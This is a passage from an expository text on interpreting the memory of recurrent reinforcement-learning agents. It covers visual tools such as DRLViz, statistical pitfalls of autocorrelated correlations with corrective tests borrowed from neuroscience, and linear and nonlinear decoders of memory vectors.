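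Expert 2 sorted by the stable rule and found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until it had collected both the red armour and the health pack. The agent has to take the red armour first, so the unit turned off around the health pack pick-up. Expert 2 read the unit as a flag for having seen the health pack, but such a flag should stay on after the pick-up. "Seen but not yet collected" fits better, and it would be more useful to the agent, which has no reason to remember where a collected item used to be.

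Expert 2 then turned to the saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the network. In one episode, the soul-sphere came into view before the agent had collected the red armour. The saliency map did not highlight the sphere, and the memory showed no visible change. When the agent saw the sphere again after collecting the first three items, the map highlighted it and the memory changed. He first guessed that the agent had not perceived the sphere the first time, but concluded that the agent had intentionally ignored it.

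The pictures don't show which of those two explanations is right. An agent that didn't detect the sphere until the end would risk picking it up early, which would be fatal. A small change spread over 60 units could also steer the agent around the sphere without being visible on a heat map.

Expert 3 started from the t-SNE map and drew a loop around a cluster. The steps inside it formed a single unbroken interval, from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. He interpreted the cluster as the agent's objective of collecting the first item. Slow drift alone could produce this kind of cluster, with a fast change marking its end when the armour appears. On their project page, Jaunet and colleagues say only that some clusters "seem to" correspond to the agent's objectives.

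All three experts rated the t-SNE map the most useful view. Experts 2 and 3 preferred to sort the units by the stable rule, and Expert 1 preferred to sort them by change. All three had trouble with the zoom because they lost sight of the units they wanted to examine. Expert 2 found the sorting rules hard to understand, and Expert 3 said he was "overwhelmed at first". He proposed sorting the units by how they respond when a chosen item enters the view, which would rank them against a task variable rather than by shape alone.

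The experts agreed that the agent handles one item at a time and stores only which items it has collected, not the position of everything it has seen. Their own findings complicate the claim that it stores only which items it has collected. Expert 2's unit became active when the agent merely saw the health pack, and the unit Expert 3 examined most closely also seemed to depend on what the agent had seen.

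### The armour unit

After selecting his cluster, Expert 3 sorted the rows by the stable rule and picked out a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. He first thought it encoded whether the agent had seen the green armour. Then he looked at other episodes. In one, the unit was grey at the start, when the replay showed no armour in view, whereas the first episode had opened with the red armour in view. In another, the green armour was in view from the beginning, and the unit was orange throughout.

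His revised reading was that the unit encodes whether the agent has seen armour of either colour. But after the agent collected the green armour, the unit stayed orange even though the red armour was still in view. So he added that the unit also encodes whether the agent has collected the green armour.

| Moment | Armour seen so far | Colour of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| First episode, start | red | blue |
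| First episode, green armour in view and afterwards | red and green | orange |
| Another episode, start | none | grey |
| A third episode, throughout | green from the start | orange |
| After collecting the green armour, with the red one in view | red and green | orange |

The first reading fits all of these observations if only orange counts as "yes", because the unit is orange exactly when the agent has seen the green armour. But it does not explain the difference between blue and grey. The second reading also fits if any strong colour counts as "yes", but it does not explain the difference between blue and orange. A unit with three levels explains all of the observations. It is grey when the agent has seen no armour, blue when the agent has seen only the red armour, and orange once the agent has seen the green armour. There is no need to add that the unit encodes the pick-up, since an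 agent that has collected the green armour has also seen it.

The three-level interpretation was made to fit five observations, and other interpretations would fit them too. If the memory starts at zero, as it usually does, the grey at the start of the second episode may be only the starting value, unrelated to armour. Orange might also mean that the agent knows where to go next, since the green armour is the first item it needs. These interpretations lead to different predictions about episodes that the expert did not describe. If the agent starts with no armour in view and sees the red armour first, the three-level unit should go from grey to blue. If the agent then walks away and sees only walls for 50 steps, the unit should stay blue, whereas a unit that only follows the current image should fade.

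Expert 3 was right to look at more episodes, and his first reading would have looked convincing if he had stopped after one. But he formed every reading after seeing the data it was meant to explain. With 128 units, several sorting rules and 20 episodes to choose from, a patient user will find some row that fits almost any explanation, even if the match is a false positive. Jaunet and colleagues say that DRLViz can neither confirm nor refute such findings, and that they are hints for hypotheses to study elsewhere, for example with statistics.

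### Does a large value mean that the agent uses the unit?

The activation rule relies on Jaunet and colleagues' argument that an unused feature is highly unlikely to be strongly active after training with modern methods such as weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation. Weight decay gives this argument some support because it shrinks every weight a little at each update. If no output depends on a unit, nothing in training pushes its incoming weights back up, so the unit's activation should fade toward zero. However, Jaunet and colleagues don't mention any of the three methods when they describe the Doom agent's training.

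The argument has a second weakness, which applies to any agent. The Doom agent's last layer computes a score for each action by multiplying every unit's value by a weight and adding up the results. A function called softmax then turns the five scores into probabilities. The effect of a unit on the current action therefore depends on its outgoing weights as much as on its value:

| Unit | Value | Weight to left | Weight to right | Weight to each other action | Effect on the action probabilities |
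|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Q | 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| R | 0.10 | 6 | −6 | 0 | odds of left over right rise 3.3-fold |

Unit P has a large activation but no effect, because its outgoing weights are zero. Unit Q has substantial weights, but it adds 1.8 to all five scores, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Unit R is almost invisible on the heat map, but it adds 0.6 to left and subtracts 0.6 from right, which multiplies the odds of left over right by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$. The activation rule would rank P first and R last.

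P could still matter if it feeds other units at the next step or the agent's value estimate. But a unit can have a large value without any of these connections, like the half-open unit described earlier, which would be near the top of the activation list. So a large value is a reason to examine a unit, but on its own it is weak evidence that the agent uses the unit, even though a health-gathering agent performed about as well with only the more active half of its units.

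He, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DynamicsExplorer*, build the outgoing weights into the picture. Their agent tilts a circular maze so that a ball rolls through a series of gates to the centre, and its LSTM has a hidden state of 256 units. Instead of showing the units, the tool runs principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden state varies most, and shows enough of them to cover over 90% of the variance. It then computes how much each direction adds to the score of each action:

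$$c_j = a_j\, W m_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of direction $j$ at that step, $m_j$ is the list of unit weights that defines the direction, and $W$ holds the last layer's weights. During one long stretch when the agent kept tilting the same way, some highly active directions contributed little to the chosen action. The calculation covers only the direct effect on the current action and misses any effect a direction has through later memory. Because of the problem with unit Q, a contribution to one action also has to be compared with the contributions to the other actions.

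The tool can also search all recorded episodes for a pattern seen in one of them, allowing for differences in speed. He and colleagues recorded 120 episodes, from 12 starting positions with 10 levels of friction. Searching for the pattern of a single direction returned matches with the ball in quite different places. Searching for two directions together found eight stretches with the same actions and the ball near the same gate. They could not extend this link between the pattern and the ball's position to the rest of the maze, and they concluded that such combinations correspond to ball position and tilt only on specific trajectories. A label based on one gate would therefore have been too general, as was the first meaning given to the armour unit.

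In another search, He and colleagues looked for the pattern that preceded a ball rolling past its gate. In all six of the closest matches, the ball overshot at the same gate, which they took to confirm that the pattern had contributed to the failure. It may have, but a ball that is about to overshoot has much the same position and speed each time, so the hidden state would look alike in those moments even if this part of it had no influence on the tilt. The tool also ignores the LSTM's cell state, as its designers acknowledge.

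### From text networks to agents

Memory heat maps began with networks that read text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei coloured each character of a text by the value of one unit as the network read it. Some units responded to things like quotation marks. This is easy with text because the input itself can label the time axis.

LSTMVis, which Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues released in 2016, added a second step. The user picks out the units that are active in one phrase, and the tool then finds other phrases with the same pattern, so the user can quickly check their first impression. *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* (2016) applied LSTMVis to a network trained on business event logs and found units that corresponded to particular events. The same paper mentions t-SNE maps of the network's event codes but omits the pictures because they showed no obvious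 clusters. If other researchers do the same, published maps will make clusters look more common than they are.

LSTMVis draws each unit as a line, which *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) argues doesn't scale to hundreds or thousands of units. DRLViz uses coloured stripes partly for that reason, and partly because stripes line up with the task variables below them. Agents are also harder to interpret than text models in one respect because, as He and colleagues point out, an agent's actions change what it sees next, whereas a text stays the same whatever the network outputs. A unit that tracks right turns will therefore also track whatever tends to come into view after one.

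Two years after DRLViz first appeared, *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented DRLIVE, a tool for recurrent agents that play Atari games. It sorts both hidden and cell states by several measures, and it lets the user alter the agent's input and watch how the memory responds. A researcher studying the armour unit, for example, could erase the red armour from the opening images and see whether the unit still turns blue.

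VISITOR, by Metz and colleagues, compares whole vectors rather than single units, because the experts they interviewed before building it did not expect much from examining individual values in a network. In the first round of testing, many of the six experts who took part made little use of its map because it was hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. The three experts who tested DRLViz had liked its map best, but they were looking at one agent in one small game, and one of them had built it.

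Few recent interactive tools show recurrent memory. *ORCAID* (2026) lets a user set a simulated robot's position and see which simple formula governs its actions in that position, and *UNIPO* (2026) explains training algorithms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five visual toolkits, the newest from 2021, but omits DRLIVE and VISITOR. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still names DRLViz and DRLIVE as tools for viewing the memory of recurrent agents.

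ASQ-IT, one of the newer tools, could still help with the weakest part of the expert study, the choice of episodes. Presented in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), it finds every clip in which the agent's behaviour matches a sequence the user describes. A similar search of the Doom recordings could collect all the episodes in which the red armour comes into view before the green one. ASQ-IT shows only behaviour, so the researcher would have to add the memory vectors to the clips.

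## Testing whether a single unit tracks health, reward or a decision

Suppose an agent with 128 units plays Doom's health gathering task. A researcher lays the health series over the memory heat map and finds a unit whose row seems to fade as health falls. Over 525 steps, the unit and health have a correlation of 0.30. This doesn't establish that the unit stores health, even though by the textbook formula two unrelated series would produce a correlation that strong less than once in a hundred billion attempts.

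The formula assumes that every step is an independent sample, but the steps here are far from independent. An agent with 63 health points at one step has about 63 at the next. A memory unit also changes slowly, because that is how it holds information. If both series happen to drift downwards over the same 50 steps, the 50 pairs of values amount to something closer to one independent sample than to 50.

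### How many independent samples an episode contains

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own values a fixed number of steps before, called the lag. The GRU unit described earlier, which kept 98.2% of its value at each step while its update gate was nearly closed, would have an autocorrelation of about 0.98 at a lag of one step.

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would leave a correlation equally uncertain. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea to work by Bartlett in 1935. The calculation multiplies the two series' autocorrelations at each lag and adds up the products. If the autocorrelations are $a$ and $b$ at lag one and shrink to $a^k$ and $b^k$ at lag $k$, the sum has a simple form:

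$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} (ab)^k} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

With both autocorrelations at 0.95, 525 steps are worth about 27 independent samples:

| Lag-one autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample size | Correlation needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 525 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 315 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 27 | 0.38 |
| 0.98 | 11 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.86 |

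*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), which deals with turn-by-turn measurements of chatbot conversations, puts this number into the ordinary test for a correlation $r$, with $n_{\text{eff}} - 2$ degrees of freedom:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{eff}}-2}{1-r^2}}$$

For the health unit, $t$ drops from 7.2 to 1.6 if both autocorrelations are 0.95. Unrelated series would then produce a correlation of 0.30 or stronger about 13% of the time.

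Because the formula uses the product $ab$, the ordinary test holds if either series has no autocorrelation, however slowly the other changes, as *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) points out. Reward in the four-item task has almost no autocorrelation, since it is −0.0001 at nearly every step. But the few pick-ups account for almost all of its variance, so a correlation with reward depends on about four events per episode, whatever the formula gives. Decisions are often autocorrelated. For example, the Doom agent in the dead end repeated one action for almost 15 steps.

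The correction is only a rough guide. It assumes that both series fluctuate around a fixed level, which is not true of a unit that switches on once and stays on. It is also very sensitive to autocorrelations near 1. Raising them from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the effective sample size, and a single episode is too short to estimate them that precisely.

### Testing every unit against every variable

DRLViz displays six task variables. Testing each of 128 units against each variable takes 768 tests, and at the 5% level about 38 would be significant even if no unit tracked anything. With the 512-unit memory that Jaunet and colleagues used for health gathering, there would be 3,072 tests and about 154 false positives.

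The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 768, or about 0.000065. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported hits that are false. Both methods use each test's p-value, the probability that unrelated data would give a result at least as strong. Neither method corrects a p-value that ignores autocorrelation. The health unit's p-value, if not corrected for autocorrelation, would fall well below the Bonferroni threshold.

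Searching by eye, as the expert did when he found the armour unit, also counts as testing. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2020) warns against using the same data to choose a measure of association and to assess its significance, and the same applies to choosing a unit. With a simulator, a researcher can easily avoid this problem by writing down the unit and the predicted pattern, recording new episodes, and running one test instead of 768.

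### False discoveries in neuroscience

The statistician Udny Yule coined the term "nonsense correlations" in 1926. His example, which Harris retells in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, was an apparent link between mortality and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Neuroscientists compare many slowly changing signals with behaviour that also changes slowly, so they face almost the same problem as someone studying an agent's memory.

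Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined the widely accepted claim that some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from one action. In a typical earlier study, an animal chose repeatedly between two options whose reward probabilities changed from one block of trials to the next. The researchers then used a learning model to estimate both action values from the animal's choices and rewards. They classed a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity was significantly related to exactly one of the two values.

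Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this analysis to 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed random walks unrelated to the task. The analysis classed 42% of them as action-value neurons. By chance, it should have classed slightly less than 10% that way, because it tested each neuron twice at the 5% level. It also classed 42% as action-value neurons when the simulated neurons did follow an action value, with realistic noise, so a high count was not evidence that any such neurons existed.

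Real recordings gave similar results. In a monkey doing a different task, 36% of motor cortex neurons passed the test when matched with action values from unrelated simulations, as did 23% of auditory neurons in anaesthetised rats. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help. For a random walk, more trials make the error worse, because weaker relationships can pass the test as the trial count grows. A 100,000-step episode therefore doesn't prevent the error if the unit and the variable both wander without returning to a usual level.

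Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice that were watching visual stimuli. He compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time, which the mice could not have known. The price correlated significantly with 70.5% of neurons, and with 34.7% after Bonferroni correction. A series of random numbers correlated significantly with only 4.9%. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the price, far fewer neurons correlated with it.

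He also tried the common remedy of shuffling the prices in time and testing whether the real correlation was stronger than the shuffled ones, but 41.5% of neurons were still significant. Shuffling destroys the prices' autocorrelation along with any real relationship, so the test compares a slowly varying series with rapidly varying ones.

Harris compared ten methods on simulated data. Each simulation had 10 neurons and 200 trials, with firing rates that drifted and sometimes shifted to a new level. The behavioural variable was either a two-valued one that changed in blocks or a continuous one that drifted like the neurons. With no real relationship between neurons and behaviour, the methods found one this often:

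| Method | Block variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, continuous stretches held out | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Cross-validation, which fits a model on some trials and tests it on others, fails here because a held-out trial lies between nearly identical training trials. Even long held-out stretches can share a trend with the rest of the session. Removing the autocorrelation first, by predicting each value from the previous one and keeping the error, helped somewhat but left too many false positives, because such a model can't fully account for sudden shifts. Many memory units seem to switch abruptly between values, so this remedy is risky for them too.

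Two other methods in the comparison, which randomise a variable or swap whole sessions, kept false positives at the intended rate. They work because they test for a relationship that recurs across repetitions of an experiment, whereas ordinary regression tests for agreement among the time points of one session.

### Randomising the variable

The most reliable test uses a variable that the researcher controls. Before an episode, the researcher draws a random schedule of damage, such as 2 points at each of 20 steps. The agent plays the episode, and the researcher correlates the unit's recorded activity with the total scheduled damage so far. The computer then draws 999 more schedules by the same rule and correlates each with the same recording, so the agent doesn't need to play again. If 20 of the 999 correlate with it at least as strongly as the real schedule does, the p-value is 21 / 1,000,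 or 0.021.

This test works however slowly the unit changes, because if damage doesn't affect the unit, the real schedule is just one more random draw and is no more likely than the invented ones to rank near the top. The test is valid with any measure of association, though a poor choice makes real effects harder to find. Because the schedule was random, a significant result also shows that the damage, or something it led to, changed the unit. The damage must be too small to kill the agent, because otherwise the schedule would also determine the length of the episode, and the invented schedules would no longer be comparable with the real one.

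The rule can't depend on what the agent does, either. Suppose damage strikes with a probability of 10% per step in most rooms but 30% in one. Under a different schedule, the agent might have walked elsewhere and faced different odds, so redrawing the whole schedule is no longer valid. Harris (2022), in *The martingale Z-test*, gives a method for such cases. Let $D_t$ be 1 if damage strikes during step $t$ and 0 otherwise, let $p_t$ be its known probability, and let $h_{t+1}$ be the unit's value one step later, when the memory can first reflect the damage. The test statistic is

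$$Z = \frac{\sum_t h_{t+1}\,(D_t - p_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_{t+1}^2\; p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

If the unit does not respond, each term in the upper sum averages zero. With $h_{t+1} = 0.6$ and a 10% risk, the term is 0.54 when damage occurs and −0.06 when it doesn't, so nine negative terms cancel one positive one. The researcher chooses a total for the lower sum in advance and stops adding steps once the sum reaches it. A $Z$ beyond ±1.96 is then significant at the 5% level.

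In Harris's example, a simulated subject couldn't see a stimulus but learned from past rewards which side it usually appeared on. An ordinary test linked the subject's choices to the stimulus with a p-value of about one in a billion, but the new test correctly found no effect. However, the new test detects only an immediate response, so it would miss a unit that responds to damage 20 steps late.

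### Swapping whole episodes

Health itself is not a random variable under the researcher's control, because it depends on which medkits the agent finds. For variables like this, the episode permutation test asks whether a unit matches the health of its own episode better than the health of other episodes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record several independent episodes under the same conditions and cut them to a common length.
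2. Correlate the unit with health in each episode and average the results.
3. Pair the unit's series from each episode with health from another, in every possible arrangement, and average again.
4. Take the share of arrangements, including the original, that do at least as well as the original. This is the p-value.

Suppose three episodes give these correlations:

| | Health, episode 1 | Health, episode 2 | Health, episode 3 |
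|---|---|---|---|
| Unit, episode 1 | **0.93** | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Unit, episode 2 | 0.69 | **0.90** | 0.75 |
| Unit, episode 3 | 0.66 | 0.73 | **0.95** |

The correlation between the unit's activity and health averages 0.93 when both come from the same episode. All the mismatched pairs are also strongly correlated, because health tends to fall over every episode and the unit's activity falls with it. All nine correlations would be significant under an ordinary test. The true pairing has a higher average than the best rearrangement, which averages 0.80, but three episodes allow only six arrangements, so the p-value can't go below 1/6.

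Five episodes give 120 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. That is low enough for one planned test, but not for 768 tests, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.000065. Reaching that threshold takes at least eight episodes (40,320 arrangements). Twenty episodes give too many arrangements to test them all, but a random sample of 100,000 is sufficient.

An agent is easier to test this way than an animal. Neuroscientists often record different neurons in each session, so the test can only show that the population as a whole is related to behaviour. In a frozen agent, unit 57 is the same unit in every episode. The researcher can also record 200 episodes overnight, each with its own seed.

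Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein cut each simulated session to its first 170 trials and left out shorter sessions. Doing the same in health gathering would remove the episodes in which the agent died early, and with them many of the low-health steps. A short common length that nearly all episodes reach is safer.

The permutation test greatly reduced the number of apparent discoveries. In Meijer's data, comparing each neuron with prices from other dates left 5.6% significant, close to the expected 5%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the test to existing recordings from rats' basal ganglia, the group of brain regions that includes the striatum. The ordinary analysis had classed 32% of those recordings as representing action values, while the permutation test classed 3.6% that way. The permutation test also misses more real cases: it detected 29% of the simulated neurons that did follow an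 action value, compared with 42% for the ordinary analysis.

### Shifting one series in time

When there is only one long episode, the linear shift test may still work. It takes the middle part of the health series and compares it with the simultaneous part of the unit's series, then with parts that start up to $N$ steps earlier or later. If the two are really linked, the simultaneous part should match best. Let $m$ be the number of shifts, including no shift, that match at least as well as the simultaneous part. The result is significant at level $\alpha$ if

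$$m \le \alpha\,(N+1)$$

With $N = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is 1, so the simultaneous part must beat all 38 shifted ones. Harris found 10 false positives in 1,000 simulations of unrelated two-valued series, and the test detected the link in 869 of 1,000 simulations where one existed.

A pick-up first appears in the agent's memory one step after it happens. A unit that tracks health perfectly but with this delay would match best at a shift of one step, so $m$ would be 2 and the result would not be significant. Raising $N$ to 99 allows a significant result with $m$ as high as 5, but the test then uses only the middle 327 of 525 steps.

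A more serious problem is that the test requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. In a short Doom episode, neither series is stationary, because health starts at the same level each time and tends to fall, and the memory starts from the same vector each time. The test is better suited to the middle of a very long ForageWorld episode, if the agent has settled into a routine.

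In a simulator, randomisation should be the first choice, with episode permutation for anything the researcher can't randomise. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* advises experimenters to randomise everything they can, since this may let them test ideas they hadn't thought of at the start. In a game, the randomised variables could include item positions, damage and starting health.

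### A policy unit mistaken for a value unit

Even when a valid test shows that a unit is related to a variable, the unit may follow something else that is correlated with that variable. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein demonstrated this in a second simulation, using a learner that adjusted its policy, the probability of choosing each option, directly from rewards and never computed an action value. They then simulated neurons that followed this probability. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons, compared with 9.5% expected by chance.

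The mistake came from requiring a neuron to be significantly related to exactly one action value. The policy depends on the difference between the two action values, so a policy neuron is related to both, in opposite directions. With noisy data, often only one of these relationships reaches significance, and the analysis treats the other as absent. Adding the animal's choice to the regression barely helped, as 36% were still misclassified.

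Their solution uses the sum and the difference of the two action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The covariance between them is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\; Q_1-Q_2) = \operatorname{Var}(Q_1) - \operatorname{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the two action values vary equally, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A policy neuron should then correlate only with the difference, a neuron for the overall value of the situation should correlate only with the sum, and an action-value neuron should correlate with both. In simulations that mixed the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, a test that required both correlations identified 32% of action-value neurons and misclassified 5% of policy neurons as action-value neurons.

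The same confusion can arise in the Doom agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together through actor-critic training. When a medkit comes into view straight ahead, the expected reward and the probability of moving forward both rise. A unit whose activation rises at that moment could be tracking either. A researcher can separate them by placing the medkit to the left in some episodes and to the right in mirror-image copies. The value should be about the same in both, but the preferred action reverses. Researchers can also read the agent's value and action probabilities directly from its output layers, whereas neuroscientists have to estimate them from behaviour.

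### The reply with stricter tests

Some of the researchers whose results were in question reanalysed their data in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021). The data were recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats, which had chosen between two arms of a maze over 383 sessions. The researchers used session permutation, simulated behaviour from a learning model, and two versions of phase randomisation, a method that scrambles the timing of a neuron's slow and fast fluctuations while keeping their strength.

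Under three of the four methods, action-value signals remained above chance in every area except one part of the striatum. Session permutation gave lower counts, but they were still above chance in several areas, including the striatum as a whole. These results are compatible with those of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, who had argued only that the earlier analyses could not establish such signals, not that the signals don't exist.

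Shin and colleagues also argued that session permutation can be too strict. In their experiments, the better arm switched at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials. Action values in different sessions therefore rose and fell at similar times, so a neuron that followed its own session's values would also match those of other sessions. The problem is extreme when an agent's health falls from 100 at the same rate in every episode. Health values from other episodes would then fit a unit's activity as well as those from its own episode, and the test could never identify a health unit. Running more episodes of the same kind would not help, but adding random damage would, because health would then differ between episodes.

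Shin and colleagues preferred phase randomisation for data organised in blocks because it kept false positives near 5% on their simulated neurons. Harris had found that it produced far too many false positives, but in simulations with a different kind of drift. Harris's neurons could shift to a new level and stay there, while Shin and colleagues' fluctuated gently around a fixed level. A memory unit that switches on when the agent sees an item is much more like Harris's neurons, so phase randomisation is a poor choice for it.

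The reanalysis also cast doubt on giving each neuron a single label. Depending on the area, between 26% and 63% of neurons that responded to an action value also responded to the sum of the two values, and between 13% and 43% responded to the difference. A unit in an agent could likewise respond to health, value and the next action at once, and a significant test for one would not show whether the unit also responds to the others.

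### Rival explanations for a health unit

Suppose the unit from the beginning of this section passes an episode permutation test on 200 new episodes. The unit is then unlikely to be a simple clock, because a clock runs the same way in every episode and would match other episodes' health equally well. Several other explanations remain, and we may not be able to distinguish them from the log because health, time and reward are linked in the game.

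A unit that seems to track health may only be responding to the last medkit. If its activation jumps at each pick-up and then decays, it will look much like health on an acid floor. Two medkits in quick succession would distinguish them. Health rises higher after the second, as long as it isn't already full, whereas a unit that only marks the latest pick-up returns to the same peak.

| What the unit may follow | What to record | Result if this explanation is right | Result if it follows health |
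|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Random damage schedules, compared at the same step | Same value whatever the damage | Lower after more damage |
| Last item taken | Two medkits in quick succession | Same peak after each | Higher peak after the second |
| Value | Equal health, with medkits in view or bare floor ahead | Higher with medkits in view | Same in both |
| Screen display | Health number covered for 50 steps | Signal disappears at once | Signal persists |

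The last row applies only if the agent sees its health on the screen. Without a display, a "health unit" can only track the agent's estimate of its health, so it should be wrong whenever the estimate is. Covering the displayed number creates an image the agent may never have seen in training, so the researcher should cover an equally large, unimportant part of the screen in other episodes and check that the unit doesn't react to the patch itself.

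Value is the hardest of the four to rule out from ordinary episodes, because more health usually means more expected reward. Adding the value estimate to an ordinary regression isn't enough, because the test still treats all steps as independent. Episode permutation alone isn't enough either, because a unit that tracks value will still match health in its own episode better than health in other episodes.

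Harris describes an approximate test for this situation. Let $x_i$ be health in episode $i$ and $y_i$ the unit's series, and let $P_{ij}$ remove from $y_i$ everything that the value estimates of episodes $i$ and $j$ can predict linearly. With $\rho$ for correlation and $N$ episodes, each episode gets a score:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\rho(x_i,\, P_{ij}\,y_i) - \rho(x_j,\, P_{ij}\,y_i)\right]$$

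The score is positive if the unit's activity, after value's effect is removed, matches its own episode's health better than the health of other episodes. If the unit follows only value, the scores average zero, which an ordinary t-test across episodes can check as long as the scores are distributed roughly symmetrically. But the method removes only a linear effect of value. A GRU unit's activity stays between −1 and 1, so it may respond to value strongly in the middle of that range and hardly at all near the ends. The curved part of that response would remain after the correction and could be mistaken for a response to health. Recording the agent at equal health with and without medkits in view avoids assuming any particular shape for the response to value.

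## Decoding information from the whole memory vector

An agent's memory can encode its health even if no single unit tracks it. Suppose unit A equals health plus elapsed time, and unit B equals elapsed time alone. If health falls at the same rate that elapsed time rises, A stays constant. Its row on the heat map is then flat, and someone testing units one at a time would overlook it. But subtracting B from A gives the agent's exact health. A decoder can find such combinations because it receives the whole memory vector at once.

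### Ridge regression

The usual decoder is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For a memory vector $h_t$ and a task variable $y_t$, it chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(y_t - w^\top h_t - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum on the left is the squared prediction error, and $\alpha$ sets how much large weights cost. If we first subtract the average from every unit and from the variable, the best weights come from one calculation:

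$$w = \left(H^\top H + \alpha I\right)^{-1} H^\top y$$

Here $H$ has one row per recorded step and one column per unit, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The penalty is there because memory units often duplicate each other. Suppose two units both carry a value $x$ that the decoder should predict. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit perfectly, but so do 100 and −99. With the second pair, an error of 0.01 in one unit becomes an error of about 1 in the prediction. Ridge regression avoids this because its penalty is 19,801$\alpha$ for the large weights and only 0.5$\alpha$ for the small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose ridge regression for ForageWorld partly because some units stayed inactive for entire episodes, which can leave ordinary regression without a unique solution. The researcher should choose $\alpha$ using episodes separate from the test episodes.

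There are two common ways to score a decoder. For a quantity such as health, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* uses

$$D = 1 - \text{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the root mean squared error. A perfect decoder scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For a yes-or-no variable, balanced accuracy is safer than plain accuracy. It averages the accuracy on "yes" steps and on "no" steps, so guessing scores 0.5 even if "yes" is rare.

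### A large weight is not a label

A decoder can give weight to a unit that doesn't store the variable, so the fitted weights don't show which units store it. In the example of units A and B, the decoder for health gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, but B contains only the time. The decoder uses B to subtract the time from A.

Small weights can mislead as well. If ten units encode health identically, ridge regression gives each about a tenth of the weight that one unit would get alone, so each looks unimportant. Weights also depend on scale. A unit that varies between −0.01 and 0.01 needs a weight 100 times larger than one that varies between −1 and 1 to have the same effect. Rescaling every unit before fitting fixes the scale problem but not the duplication problem.

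Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the weights of decoders for past and future positions, unit by unit. The decoders relied on overlapping sets of units, with less overlap for positions further away in time. This comparison describes how the decoders work, but to call one group "past units" and the other "future units", a researcher would also have to show that each group carries its own information when the other is left out.

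### Linear and nonlinear decoders

A linear decoder can only compute a weighted sum of the units in memory. This suits an agent like the one in Doom, whose last layer does the same, because that layer could directly use anything the decoder can recover. But the recurrent update is nonlinear, so an agent can also use information that a linear decoder misses.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) give a likely example in *ALER*. Their agent combines an LSTM with separate memory slots and plays T-mazes in which marks on the floor, called runes, change the meaning of the cue. An invert rune reverses the direction the agent must turn, a skip rune cancels the next rune, and a repeat rune applies the last effective rune again. With all three runes in use, the agents had a success rate of 1.00 on 300 new episodes. A linear decoder of the LSTM's hidden state recovered the original cue with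 a balanced accuracy of 0.98, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.70 for whether an inversion was in force and 0.64 for whether a skip was pending.

The agents solved every episode, so they almost certainly took the inversions into account. The memory may store the original cue and the currently correct turn. An inversion is in effect when these two differ. No weighted sum of the two values can separate the cases where they differ from those where they match, but a decoder that can multiply the values would separate them perfectly.

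Nonlinear decoders have the opposite weakness. If a memory kept a list of the agent's recent moves, a large enough decoder could add them up to get the agent's position, even if the agent had never computed it. The decoder's accuracy would then come partly from its own computation. It makes sense to fit both linear and nonlinear decoders and to apply the same controls to the nonlinear one.

The choice of variable also limits the decoder's score. In the earlier soul-sphere example, the ideal belief gave 83% to room B and 17% to room A. Even from a perfect memory, a decoder trained on the sphere's true location could name the right room only 83% of the time in such situations. The errors would come from the agent's limited observations, though a score of 0.83 would look like a gap in its memory.

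### Splitting by episode

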